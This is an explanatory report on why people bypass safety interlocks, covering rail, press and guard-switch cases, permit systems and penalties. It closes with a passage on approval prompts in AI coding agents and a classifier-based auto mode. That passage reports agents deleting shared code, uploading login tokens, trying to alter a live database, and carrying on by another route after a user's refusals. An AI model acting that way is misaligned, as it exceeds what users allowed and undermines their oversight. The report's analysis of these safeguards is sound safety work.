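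According to UrbanToronto's *Hinton train collision*, many drivers found the dead man's pedal tiresome to hold down, so they put a heavy weight on it, often a worn-out brake shoe. Because the collision destroyed the leading locomotive, nobody could establish whether its driver had done this.

Foisy favoured a newer device, the reset safety control, which requires the crew to repeat an action, such as pushing a button. The crew can't bypass it by weighing it down with a brake shoe, as they can with a pedal. The freight train's second locomotive had one of these devices, but the railway had no policy of putting such locomotives in front. Foisy thought the train would "far more likely" have stopped if the device had been in the leading locomotive. Even then, the train might not have stopped, because a driver who is awake but inattentive may press the button and still miss a signal.

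#### Waterfall, 2003

Sydney's Tangara trains had a pedal that the driver had to hold in a middle position. Too much or too little pressure set off the emergency brakes, so a brake shoe placed on the pedal should not have defeated it. Drivers could twist and hold a handle instead of using the pedal.

On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train accelerated from Waterfall station at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 kilometres per hour. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, *Waterfall*, concluded that the driver had very probably become incapacitated. The deadman pedal did not stop the train, although it passed a test after the accident.

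Investigators found that the pedal took much less force to hold than to engage. On six trains they measured, engaging it took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kilograms. It stayed engaged until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. No specification set a minimum release force. In a simulator, volunteers who weighed more than 110 kilograms pretended to be unconscious and held the pedal in place with just the weight of their legs. The driver had weighed about 118 kilograms.

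An instructor had reported the problem in November 1988, the year the trains entered service. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce it, but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible with a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. The World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported testimony that in 1994 and 1999 an expert had recommended an additional device to check that the driver was alert. A railway committee dismissed the idea, insisting the train's motion would dislodge an unconscious driver's foot. After the accident, investigators repeated some of their simulator tests on a moving train and got the same results.

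Some drivers deliberately wedged the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal to hold the pedal in the middle position. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in all of them. Eight also had a gum-like substance, apparently to stop a stick from slipping. If only 90% of the fleet had carried such marks, there would have been about a 5% chance of all 29 cars being marked (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so nearly every car in the fleet probably had them. But one driver can mark many cars, and maintenance staff may have used sticks too, so we can't tell how many drivers did this.

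Witnesses also mentioned elastic bands and bags on the twist handle. Drivers had complained that the controls caused injuries similar to repetitive strain, so they had a reason to want relief. The middle position made a simple weight useless, but it did not relieve the discomfort.

#### Vigilance controls

A vigilance control guards against both an unconscious driver and a wedged stick. After a set time it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes if the driver still hasn't responded. Modern versions adjust to the train's speed and count ordinary driving actions as a response, so a busy driver doesn't have to keep pressing a button.

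The length of a vigilance control's cycle can determine whether it brakes the train in time. At Waterfall, the driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 68 seconds before the train passed a later signal. The most modern devices could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds. A study for the inquiry concluded that a vigilance control like the one on some of the region's intercity trains would have slowed the train enough to prevent the accident. A device with a 90-second cycle would not even have started braking before the train passed that signal.

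The NSW Ministry of Transport warns that on other stretches of track a train could overturn in less time than a vigilance control's shortest cycle, so it does not regard the control as a completely reliable substitute for a pedal that reacts at once. Lawyers for the Tangara's manufacturer argued that any pedal would have limitations too. A train with both devices has some protection if the driver suddenly collapses and some if an object or a heavy leg is holding the pedal down.

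### Two-hand controls

A factory press closes a tool on a piece of metal with enough force to crush a hand. To keep both hands away from the tool, some presses start only when the operator pushes two buttons set well apart.

An operator who wants a hand free can tape down one of the press's two buttons. To keep this from working, designers require the operator to push both buttons almost together, commonly within half a second, and to release both before the next cycle. If one button is already taped down when the operator pushes the other, the control detects that the first went down much earlier and does not start the press. If someone tapes a button during a cycle, the control never detects its release and does not start the next cycle.

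The operator may then press one button with an elbow and the other with a hand, or lay a piece of wood across both. Designers can make this harder by placing the buttons farther apart or fitting collars that keep out anything wider than a finger. Neither measure stops a colleague from pressing one of the buttons, or a skilled worker from building a device that presses and releases both at the right times.

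Total protection against defeat of a two-hand control is impossible, according to ISO 13851, the international standard on these controls, as cited in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how often people succeed. It is easy to accept because the control detects movement of the buttons but cannot detect whose hands, if any, are moving them. For the same reason, a two-hand control does not protect a second person who reaches into the press.

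### Switches on guard doors

ISO 14119 divides the devices that detect whether a guard is shut into five types. The types are numbered by how the devices work, not by strength. The last column gives one obvious bypass for each.

| Type | How it works | Example | An obvious bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By contact, no code | Cam on a door hinge | Remove the switch from its mounting |
| 2 | By contact, coded | Metal tongue that fits a slot | Insert a spare tongue |
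| 3 | Without contact, no code | Proximity switch | Put a piece of metal on the sensor |
| 4 | Without contact, coded | Radio tag | Hold a matching tag against the sensor |
| 5 | By trapping and releasing keys | Key-operated switch and door lock | Use a duplicate key |

A simple type 1 switch is harder to bypass if the door presses its plunger when opening rather than when closing. Taping the plunger down then imitates an open door, which keeps the machine off, instead of a closed one. In this arrangement, the opening door can also force the switch's contacts apart through rigid parts, so that separating them does not depend on a spring.

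#### Coding

A coded device accepts only an actuator with the right shape or signal. ISO calls the coding low-level if up to 9 variations are available, medium-level for 10 to 1,000, and high-level for more than 1,000.

If a factory spread nine actuator codes evenly across 90 guard doors, each code would fit about ten doors, so a worker could borrow an actuator from another machine. If it instead gave each door one of 1,001 codes at random, the chance that any of the other 89 actuators would fit a given door would be less than 9%. However, many manufacturers' tongue switches all accept the same tongue, so any spare tongue will work.

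High-level coding makes it harder to find a substitute, but does nothing if the firm keeps matching spares in an open drawer.

#### Fixings and hidden mounting

Coding also doesn't stop someone from unscrewing the door's own tongue and leaving it in the switch, which was a common bypass in the German study.

Rivets, welds or one-way screws can keep the actuator on the guard. Ordinary screws are not enough, because workers usually have a screwdriver nearby. The switch needs fixings that are just as hard to remove, or someone may unscrew it and attach it to an actuator elsewhere. Designers can also mount the switch behind a panel or somewhere else that nobody can reach through the open door. A worker who doesn't see the switch is less likely to think of holding a magnet against it.

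These measures make maintenance slower. A fitter may have to drill out rivets to replace a worn actuator, and a long wait for the fitter gives the operator a new incentive to bypass the switch. Dirt can also encourage bypassing. The 2021 draft of the standard has a separate section on dust in type 2 and type 5 devices, which both rely on a part entering an opening. A tongue switch clogged with metal chips will cause false trips, so a sealed type 4 sensor might reduce bypassing there by avoiding those trips, regardless of its coding.

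### Checking that the switch changes

A jumper wire in the control cabinet defeats even the best-coded interlock switch, but the signal from the jumper never changes. The remedy is to design the control system to require a change in the signal, as a vigilance control does.

If the operator has to open the door to remove each part, the controller can block the next cycle until the door signal has changed to open and back to closed. A jumper wire cannot produce that change. For a door that people rarely open, the controller can require one opening and closing at the start of each shift.

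A controller can also compare two switches on the same door and stop the machine if one signals that the door is open and the other that it is closed. A person would then have to bypass both switches. ISO defines automatic monitoring in terms of component faults, but the same function can also detect many bypasses.

The check has to match how often the work requires the door to be opened. If a fixture holds several parts, a controller set to require an opening for each one would keep stopping the machine needlessly. A check at the start of the shift avoids this problem but catches only bypasses left in place overnight. An operator can open the door once to pass the check, then insert a spare tongue. A check on every cycle forces the operator to imitate the opening each time, so the bypass saves less than intended.

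### Trapped keys

A trapped-key system makes people do things in a fixed order, because each step releases the key for the next one. The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 made these systems the fifth type of interlocking device. Here is one complete sequence for a fenced area with a gate:

1. While the machine runs, the switch on the control panel holds key A, and nobody can remove it.
2. The operator turns key A to stop the machine. Once all movement has ceased, the switch releases the key. The machine can't start without it.
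3. The operator carries key A to the gate and turns it in the lock. The lock traps key A and releases key B.
4. The operator removes key B, which allows the gate to open, and takes it inside. The lock will not give back key A until key B returns.
5. After the work, the operator leaves, closes the gate and puts key B back. The lock secures the gate, traps key B and releases key A.
6. The operator returns key A to the control panel, and the machine can start again.

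Nobody can restart the machine in the normal way without the key in the pocket of the person inside, so that person needs no warning sign or radio. ISO calls key B a personnel key. If several people go in, each should have one. Otherwise the person with the only key could leave, lock the gate and restart the machine with a colleague still inside. A locked gate also has to open from the inside, and the 2021 draft covers ways to release a guard lock where a person can get fully inside.

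This method could help prevent mix-ups like the one at Illiopolis. If the reactor being cleaned had released a key that fitted only its own bottom valve, the operator could not have used the key on the reactor next door. The operator could still have bypassed the interlock with the emergency air hose, unless using the hose also required the right key.

Someone with a duplicate of key A could put it in the control panel and run the machine while the gate is open and the original key is in the gate lock. ISO therefore counts uncontrolled spare and master keys among the objects that designers must expect people to use to bypass an interlock. Its draft has separate clauses on the coding, retention and reproduction of keys.

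Fortress Safety gives its keys unique codes, engraves the keys to match their locks and keeps a database of where each code is in use, according to its paper *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices* (2025). These measures should prevent two locks on a site from accidentally sharing a key. They offer less protection against a manager who orders a spare because walking to the gate takes too long, so a firm also needs to decide who may order one.

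### Is harder always better?

The two train inquiries provide the best evidence that designs that are harder to bypass help. Foisy and the study on Waterfall both concluded that a device requiring repeated responses would probably have prevented the accident, or at least been far more likely to prevent it. But each reconstructs a single accident, and neither compares how often drivers bypassed the old and new devices.

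There is also evidence that people adapt to stronger safeguards. The Tangara's pedal had to be held in a middle position, and drivers found a stick that held it there. The master of the *James Watt* kept the key to the valve in his pocket, and the engineer took it. In both cases the incentive to bypass the safeguard remained. These examples show that a stronger safeguard can lead to a different bypass, but not how often, because people who gave up left no wear marks or court records.

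The idea that a strong lock leads people to use a worse kind of bypass is based mainly on expert opinion and engineering logic. An operator who can't remove a tongue may ask an electrician for a jumper wire. Wires are harder for inspectors to find, and where several door switches share a circuit, one wire can disable them all. Software bypasses were rare in the German study, but that is weak evidence of what people would do if the simpler methods stopped working.

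ISO's order, to reduce the motivation first and then add difficulty, is sensible. The lathe in the previous section, with its invented figures, helps to explain why. Its original door cost the operator 20 minutes a shift, so a bypass that took 12 minutes to make, the average in the German cases, would pay for itself within one shift. Stronger fixings might raise the time to two hours, which the operator would recover in:

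120 ÷ 20 = 6 shifts

If the firm improves the door so that it adds only 4 minutes to a shift, the same two hours take 30 shifts to recover. A bypass lasts for months, so a one-time difficulty may not deter anyone with a strong daily incentive. Vigilance controls and checks on every cycle have an advantage because they make the bypass inconvenient each time.

Besides taking time, a bypass can require skill or be hard to excuse. Many operators could unscrew a tongue, but fewer could rewire a cabinet, and fewer still would drill out a rivet, because that is difficult to pass off as an oversight. Stronger devices probably stop casual bypasses better than determined ones. A firm can justify them for that reason, as long as it doesn't treat them as a substitute for fixing the door.

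To tell whether a stronger device works, a plant has to count every kind of bypass. Suppose inspectors find 30 bypassed tongue switches and 2 jumper wires. The plant replaces the switches with high-coded, riveted ones, and a year later inspectors find 4 bypassed switches and 12 jumper wires. Bypasses at the switches have fallen by 87%, but the total has only halved, from 32 to 16. If each jumper wire disables three doors, more doors could be unprotected than before.

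## Permits, records and penalties for bypassing

Plants sometimes have to bypass an interlock to test it, repair it or start the equipment it protects. A permit system allows this for a limited time with other protection in place, and leaves a record that managers can check. The law also penalizes bypassing without such precautions, though it is hard to tell how well the penalties work.

### Why some bypasses are necessary

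Suppose an interlock closes the inlet valve of a tank when the liquid gets too high. To test the level sensor, a technician has to simulate a high level, which would close the valve and interrupt production unless the interlock is bypassed. An interlock that stops a pump when the flow is too low would also keep it from starting, because there is no flow until the pump runs. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists scheduled testing, repair and start-up as times when people may need to bypass a safeguard, and gives low-flow safeguards on pumps as an example for start-up.

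If a company forbids all bypassing, a technician can shut the plant down for every test, skip the test, or bypass the interlock without telling anyone. Production pressure discourages shutdowns, and managers are unlikely to hear about skipped tests or secret bypasses. The oil company Oxy therefore has its workers promise to get authorisation before they disable safety equipment, rather than promise never to disable it.

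A plant can reduce the number of bypasses it needs. It can schedule tests during planned shutdowns. It can also fit three sensors and have the interlock act when any two detect danger, so that a technician can repair one while the other two keep working. The plant can name some devices that nobody may bypass, as long as it provides another way to maintain them.

### An authorised bypass from request to removal

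A tank's level sensor appears to have failed, and a technician wants to replace it without stopping production. The request should state which interlock the technician wants to bypass, why, and for how long. The sample permit in Pine Chemicals Association International's *Best Practices for Temporary Interlock Bypass* (2018) also asks for the interlock's purpose. The applicant should look this up in the plant's hazard analysis and drawings rather than rely on memory, because the people who skipped the gas washes at Sterigenics were sure they knew what the washes were for and were wrong. The applicant also needs to check the level with a second gauge, because the sensor may be right and the tank too full.

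Next, someone checks the hazards by working out what could go wrong during the bypass and what the early symptoms would be, then rating the risk. The Pine Chemicals Association suggests choosing a safer time, such as a day shift, a period of stable operation or a run with less hazardous chemicals. AIChE advises against combining a bypass with other unusual changes to the process.

The people who approve a bypass must understand the hazard, and at least one of them should not be responsible for production. The sample permit requires the plant manager to approve every high-risk bypass. This puts the decision at a senior level, but plant managers usually have production targets, so a process safety engineer with the power to refuse would be a useful second signatory. Even independent approvers need enough time. AIChE warns that pressure to issue permits can produce a "seems OK to proceed" mindset.

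#### Substitute protection

While the interlock is bypassed, another device must do its job, or a person must if no device can. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long served on the American committee for process-safety standards, says that person's instructions need to state which measurement to watch, at what value to act, and what to do. He adds that the plant has to check whether a human can respond in time.

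Suppose the tank's operator must act when the liquid is 60 centimetres below the top. The operator reads a gauge every 10 minutes and needs 5 minutes to reach and close the valve. In the worst case, the liquid passes the limit just after a reading, and the operator closes the valve 15 minutes later. If the level rises 2 centimetres a minute, the tank overflows 30 minutes after the liquid passes the limit, so the operator has enough time. At 6 centimetres a minute, it overflows after 10 minutes, so the plant needs a different safeguard or has to stop filling the tank.

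#### Indication and time limit

Everyone who relies on the interlock, including the next shift, has to know that it is off. The permit can hang at the operator's workstation, and the control screen can list every open bypass.

The permit also needs an expiry time. The *EHSS North America Business Critical EHS Device Bypass Permit*, a form used by the fertiliser company Mosaic, is valid for seven days, after which staff must obtain a new permit. Many engineers assume a repair takes 72 hours when they calculate how reliable a safety system will be. According to Marszal, that figure is based on a device that fails at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday and is left for Monday's day shift to repair.

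A short calculation with invented figures shows why the limit matters. Suppose an interlock fails to work 1% of the time when it is in service. One 72-hour bypass a year removes it for another:

72 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.8% of the year

That nearly doubles the time without protection. A bypass that lasts 30 days removes the interlock for 8.2% of the year, raising the total to about nine times the original 1%. Good substitute protection reduces the extra risk, but people tire of substitutes such as reading a gauge every 10 minutes. CCPS, AIChE's centre for process safety, says long bypasses need re-evaluation in case conditions have changed and the substitute protection is no longer suitable.

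#### Removal and proof

When the new sensor is in place, the technician removes the bypass and somebody else confirms that the interlock works. The sample permit includes a check that the interlock has returned to normal and requires a signature to close the job. Simulating a high level and watching the inlet valve close is better evidence than a signature from someone who only looked at a switch. If this test would disrupt production, the technician can at least confirm that the signal reaches the controller and that no bypass remains active, and leave the valve test for the next shutdown.

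### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, such as the tank's interlock, and ISA 84 is its American counterpart. ISO 14119 covers interlocks on machine guards. HSE regards the British edition of IEC 61511 as relevant good practice, so its inspectors can measure a chemical plant against it. In 2018, the Pine Chemicals Association found no comprehensive US regulation on temporary bypasses, though the federal rule on managing changes at hazardous plants covers them indirectly.

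The trade website Instrumentation Tools quotes the main clauses on bypassing. A plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must set a time limit for the bypass and tell operators what to do before, during and at the end of it. Every bypass must be authorised and indicated, and the plant must log its status. Alarms and the manual shutdown must keep working during a bypass, so that an operator can still see the danger and stop the process.

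The 2016 edition requires bypass switches to be protected against unauthorised use, for example with key locks or passwords "in conjunction with effective management controls". The management controls matter because a password gives little protection if people leave their logins open for others to use, as supervisors at Bayer did.

Kenexis describes several ways to meet the requirement. A separate key switch for every sensor is the most straightforward, but it takes up space and costs money. Many plants instead put the bypass buttons on the control screen and add one physical "enable" key. The safety system accepts a bypass only if the operator has selected it on the screen and the key is turned, so a faulty message from the screen cannot trigger a bypass while the key is off. But people may leave the key turned, and then the screen alone can trigger a bypass.

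Another design needs no key. The control screen sends a bypass request, the safety system returns a confirmation prompt, and the bypass starts only after the screen sends the confirmation. This exchange protects against garbled messages but doesn't stop an unauthorised person from pressing "confirm", so the plant still has to restrict access.

IEC 61511 has separate rules for forcing, in which an engineer uses the programming software to fix a signal's value. A forced level signal might stay at 50% however full the tank is. The standard does not allow forcing while the safety system is in service unless procedures and access security control it. The system must also announce the forcing or sound an alarm.

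### Kuraray America, 2018

On 19 May 2018, an operator at Kuraray's plant in Pasadena, Texas, disabled an interlock without using the plant's bypass procedure. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) gives a minute-by-minute account. The plant made a plastic from ethylene, a flammable gas, and staff were restarting one of its reactors after maintenance. If the pressure reached 640 pounds per square inch (psi), an interlock was set to cut off the ethylene supply and send chilled liquid through a heat exchanger to cool the gas and lower the pressure.

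That morning, methanol would not drain from the reactor. At 7:37 a.m., the operator triggered the interlock by hand while looking for the cause. This didn't help, and at 7:41 he turned its switch to "off". Eight minutes later, staff found that someone had left a manual valve closed. They opened it and the methanol flowed, but nobody turned the interlock back on.

The pressure passed 640 psi at 9:01, and the interlock did nothing. Operators sent some gas to the flare, a burner for waste gas, but limited the amount because the plant's environmental permit restricted emissions. They also forgot that this reactor's relief valve was set to open at 740 psi, compared with 1,150 psi on the other three. At 10:05 a second operator took over the reactor. At 10:28 the relief system opened at 719 psi and blew ethylene sideways towards contractors, where a welding machine probably ignited it. Twenty-three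 people were injured by the fire or while escaping it.

The bypass was needed for eight minutes, but the interlock stayed off for another 2 hours and 39 minutes before the release. A ten-minute timer would have restored it at 7:51, 70 minutes before the pressure reached its limit. AIChE recommends such timers for start-up bypasses. A permit at the workstation would also have given the second operator a reason to ask about the interlock. An on-screen message might have been less effective, because the control system recorded 552 alarms between 7:00 and 10:28.

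The CSB timeline offers some evidence that the interlock might have prevented the release. After the operator triggered the interlock at 7:37, chilled liquid kept flowing for nearly an hour, and the pressure fell from 539 psi at 7:30 to 501 psi at 8:00. It rose only to 520 psi by 8:30, even as operators added more heat. Within eight minutes of the operator closing the chilled-liquid valve at 8:31, the pressure had jumped to 569 psi. Cooling therefore seems to have had a strong effect. But it also turned more ethylene into liquid, which would boil off again if the reactor warmed up, so the interlock might only have delayed the release.

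The CSB names the sideways relief piping as the cause of the accident, because a release directed safely upwards should not have hurt anyone. It lists the disabled interlock among many failures that let the pressure build. The operator turned the interlock off while troubleshooting, and the CSB does not link that decision to a production target. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited Kuraray for failing to use its bypass procedure. The three-position switch on the panel had made the procedure easy to skip.

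### Reading a bypass register

A bypass register lists every authorised bypass, past and present. A manager should look at how many are open, how old they are, how often the same device appears, and how often people have extended a permit. The Pine Chemicals Association recommends that the plant manager review longer bypasses every week, and that the plant check completed permits for frequently bypassed interlocks.

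The following register covers 90 days at an invented plant that uses seven-day permits.

| Interlock | Bypasses | Total hours | Extensions | Open now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow, pump 3 | 15 | 30 | 0 | None |
| High level, tank 1 | 3 | 60 | 0 | None |
| Gas detector, compressor house | 1 | 1,080 | 6 | One, 45 days old |
| Five others, once each | 5 | 20 | 0 | None |
| Total | 24 | 1,190 | 6 | One |

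Pump 3 accounts for 15 of the 24 bypasses, or 63%. Operators bypass its interlock at every start-up because the flow takes three minutes to build up, and they leave the bypass on for two hours. Better discipline might shorten this, but it would not remove the need. Engineers can instead have the control system ignore low flow for the first three minutes after the pump starts and then restore the interlock automatically. Over 15 start-ups, the time without protection would fall from 30 hours to:

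15 × 3 minutes = 45 minutes

The operators would also have 15 fewer permits to request, so the people who approve permits could spend more time on the other nine.

The gas detector appears only once but accounts for 91% of the bypass hours, so a manager who looked only at the number of open bypasses, which is one, could be falsely reassured. Its bypass has been extended six times, which suggests that the plant has got used to running without it. Someone should find out whether the repair is waiting for a part, money or a shutdown, and whether the plant should keep running in the meantime.

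A short register can also mean that people aren't recording their bypasses. Inspectors can check by comparing the register with the bypasses they find on the equipment. If they find ten and the register lists six of them, 40% are unauthorised or unrecorded. A company should be careful about rewarding managers for a low number of entries, because the easiest way to reduce the number is to stop recording bypasses.

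### The Chase collision and the US tampering rules

On 4 January 1987, three Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train. The collision killed 16 people. The freight locomotives had a display in the cab that repeated the signals beside the track, and a whistle that sounded when a signal became more restrictive. Investigators found tape muffling the whistle and a bulb missing from the display.

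The disabled warnings only partly explain why the freight train failed to stop. Both crew members had smoked marijuana, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's impairment. It also criticised the lack of an automatic backup that would have braked the train. A working whistle might have alerted the driver, but could not have applied the brakes. The driver later received a five-year prison sentence for manslaughter.

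In the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 1988, Congress made individual railway workers liable to civil penalties for wilful safety violations and told the Federal Railroad Administration to prohibit tampering with safety devices. The agency's rules, issued in 1989, cover locomotive equipment that checks whether the driver is alert and obeying signals, and equipment that records how the train is running. Anyone who wilfully disables such a device, or knowingly drives a train whose leading locomotive has a disabled one, can be fined and disqualified from safety-related work. The railway is liable for running such a train even if its managers did not know about the tampering.

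The rules also allow a crew to switch a device off in certain cases, such as when it fails during a journey. Otherwise, a driver with a faulty alarm sounding would have to stop the train or break the law. Congress also required automatic train control on trains using the Northeast Corridor, the line through Chase, which provided the backup that had been missing.

The effects of these measures are hard to separate. To learn whether the penalties reduced tampering, researchers would need inspection results from before and after 1989, preferably from lines where the equipment did not change. A fall in collisions would not prove that tampering had fallen, because automatic braking can prevent collisions even when drivers tamper as often as before.

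### European machinery law

The European Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to fit guards and protective devices that are not easy to bypass or disable. Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the directive, keeps this requirement. Under a correction to its text, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers are still working under the directive in December 2026.

The regulation also requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in software that matters for its safety compliance. The machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. The log's purpose is to let the manufacturer demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request.

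The logging requirement could help investigators trace a bypass made by changing the program, which a person looking at the machine would miss. It helps much less with the bypasses inspectors mostly found in Germany, because a metal tongue left in a switch doesn't change any software. The requirement applies only to machinery placed on the market under the new regulation, so most factories will have older machines without such logs for many years.

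### Penalties on workers and employers

British law can punish both workers and employers when interlocks are bypassed. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 makes it an offence for anyone to interfere intentionally or recklessly with safety equipment, and separate regulations require employers to protect people from dangerous machine parts. In one case, Hyspec Engineering had overridden the interlocks on a lathe, which let it run with the doors open. An apprentice's clothing caught on the rotating bar, and he was seriously injured. The company pleaded guilty and paid an £80,000 fine, according to the employment consultancy WorkNest.

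A fine of that size may not deter a company that looks only at the money. The original lathe door in the earlier example cost 20 minutes a shift, or about 73 hours over 220 shifts. If an hour of machine time is worth £60, a bypass gains about £4,400 a year. The fine alone outweighs the gain only if the yearly chance of receiving it is more than:

£4,400 ÷ £80,000 = 5.5%

A company that expects prosecution only after a serious injury may think it is unlikely to be prosecuted. Compensation, lost production and higher insurance premiums add to the cost of bypassing interlocks, but they too mostly follow an accident. More frequent inspections would therefore probably deter bypassing better than larger fines after injuries.

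Penalties on workers have a similar weakness. A penalty that applies only after an accident, like that in the steamboat law of 1838, does little to deter people who don't expect an accident. A penalty for the bypass itself could have more effect, but it would also give workers another reason to hide bypasses, including those a colleague made or the previous shift left in place.

Employers can change the things that make bypassing worthwhile, such as a weak heater, a slow door or an unrealistic target, and they keep most of the extra output. This is a good reason to direct the main penalties at them. Employers should be liable whether or not managers knew about the bypass, as they are under the American railway rules. Otherwise, managers would have a reason not to look. A court or inspector should also ask what the company changed about the job, because it may only have dismissed an operator.

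Penalties on individuals still have a place. The steamboat law of 1852 punished people who loaded a safety valve even if acting under orders, which gave crew members grounds to refuse. A similar rule is fair today if the worker knew about the danger and had a practical way to stop or get a permit. It is much less fair if the only permit holder has gone home and the supervisor expects the machine to be running in the morning.

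## Approval prompts in AI coding tools

Many AI coding tools ask for approval before running commands on a user's computer. Users of one such tool, Claude Code, approve nearly all of these requests, and many have turned some or all of them off. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, began replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The check leaves users much less reason to bypass safeguards, and it probably stops more dangerous commands than a tired user does, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

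### Why each prompt stops the work

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools for working on a computer. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs shell commands, which can start programs, delete files or send data over the internet. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, and a single task can take hundreds of steps.

Some of the steps a coding agent takes can do damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, agents at the company have deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent was working on its task but went further than the user intended.

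A permission prompt shows the user the action the agent proposes and, like an interlock, stops the work until the user answers. Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

The condition is weak, however, because a permission prompt detects only that someone pressed a key, whereas the valve interlock at Illiopolis measured the pressure in the reactor. A user can defeat the prompt by approving without reading, which takes less effort than unscrewing a switch. The tool also has settings that turn the prompts off entirely.

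### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a plan for a whole job, they reject 39% of the plans. The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that people read plans and approve prompts without reading them. Careful review can also produce a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than for safety.

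Users' settings are better evidence of bypassing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode, which skips the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule exempting some shell commands from the prompts, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

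These numbers come from usage data, whereas the 37% figure for German metalworking averages people's opinions. But the usage numbers combine serious and trivial cases. The 62% includes both people who never see a prompt and people who clicked "don't ask again" once. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only on isolated systems, which have other protection. Some of the 25% of sessions may have been legitimate because they ran on such systems, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

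Independent research supports the idea that time pressure and repetition make people less attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something", and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

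More than three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges than at other requests. They were volunteers describing their own habits, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

Prompts can also be hard to understand, and even a careful user can't judge a command properly without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command but not its effect on the files.

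Users who turn off prompts may still supervise the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly drifting off its task, but it helps little when a command deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

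### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and current versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. In auto mode, the system handles actions as follows:

1. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also take actions that the user has exempted with a narrow rule.
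2. It can edit files inside the project folder, where programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo a change.
3. A classifier, which is a second AI model, checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again with more careful reasoning.

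Letting routine actions pass removes the main incentive to bypass, which is the constant interruption. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes by morning. His colleagues had hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Anthropic chose the customers in this account, so they may not be typical.

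Anthropic also found that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more proposed code changes. Some may already have been more productive, but a safeguard that speeds up work still has a clear advantage over one that slows it down.

#### Broad exemptions

Auto mode ignores user rules that would let almost anything run, such as one that allows every Python command. Users wrote these rules to avoid prompts, and auto mode removes most prompts anyway, so users lose little without the rules. A factory could similarly fix a slow interlocked door at the same time as it collects the spare keys workers use to bypass the interlock.

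The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules is incomplete, so rules missing from the list may still let actions skip the classifier.

#### Blocks and retries

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt instead of stopping the job, so users have less reason to turn the check off. Anthropic has also stopped charging many subscribers for the classifier's computing, so they save no money by switching to another mode.

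When an agent retries after a refusal, the user may not know whether the new approach respects it. This happened to one person Salerno and colleagues interviewed, who had refused several requests and then saw the agent carry on in another way. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Auto mode instructs the agent not to work around a block, but this works only if the agent follows the instruction.

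After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person for approval. If nobody is available, it ends the run. These prompts should be rare, so users are less likely to approve them out of habit.

#### An independent approver

At Sterigenics, asking for approval didn't help because the supervisor shared the technicians' mistaken belief about the gas. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by showing the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a mistaken argument in those explanations can't affect the classifier's decision. However, the classifier and the agent are both Anthropic models, and they may independently make some of the same mistakes.

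All these features make bypassing less attractive, but Anthropic's figures on bypassing predate the change of default on 14 August. Comparing the share of sessions in bypass mode before and after that date would show whether bypassing has become less common.

### People compared with the classifier

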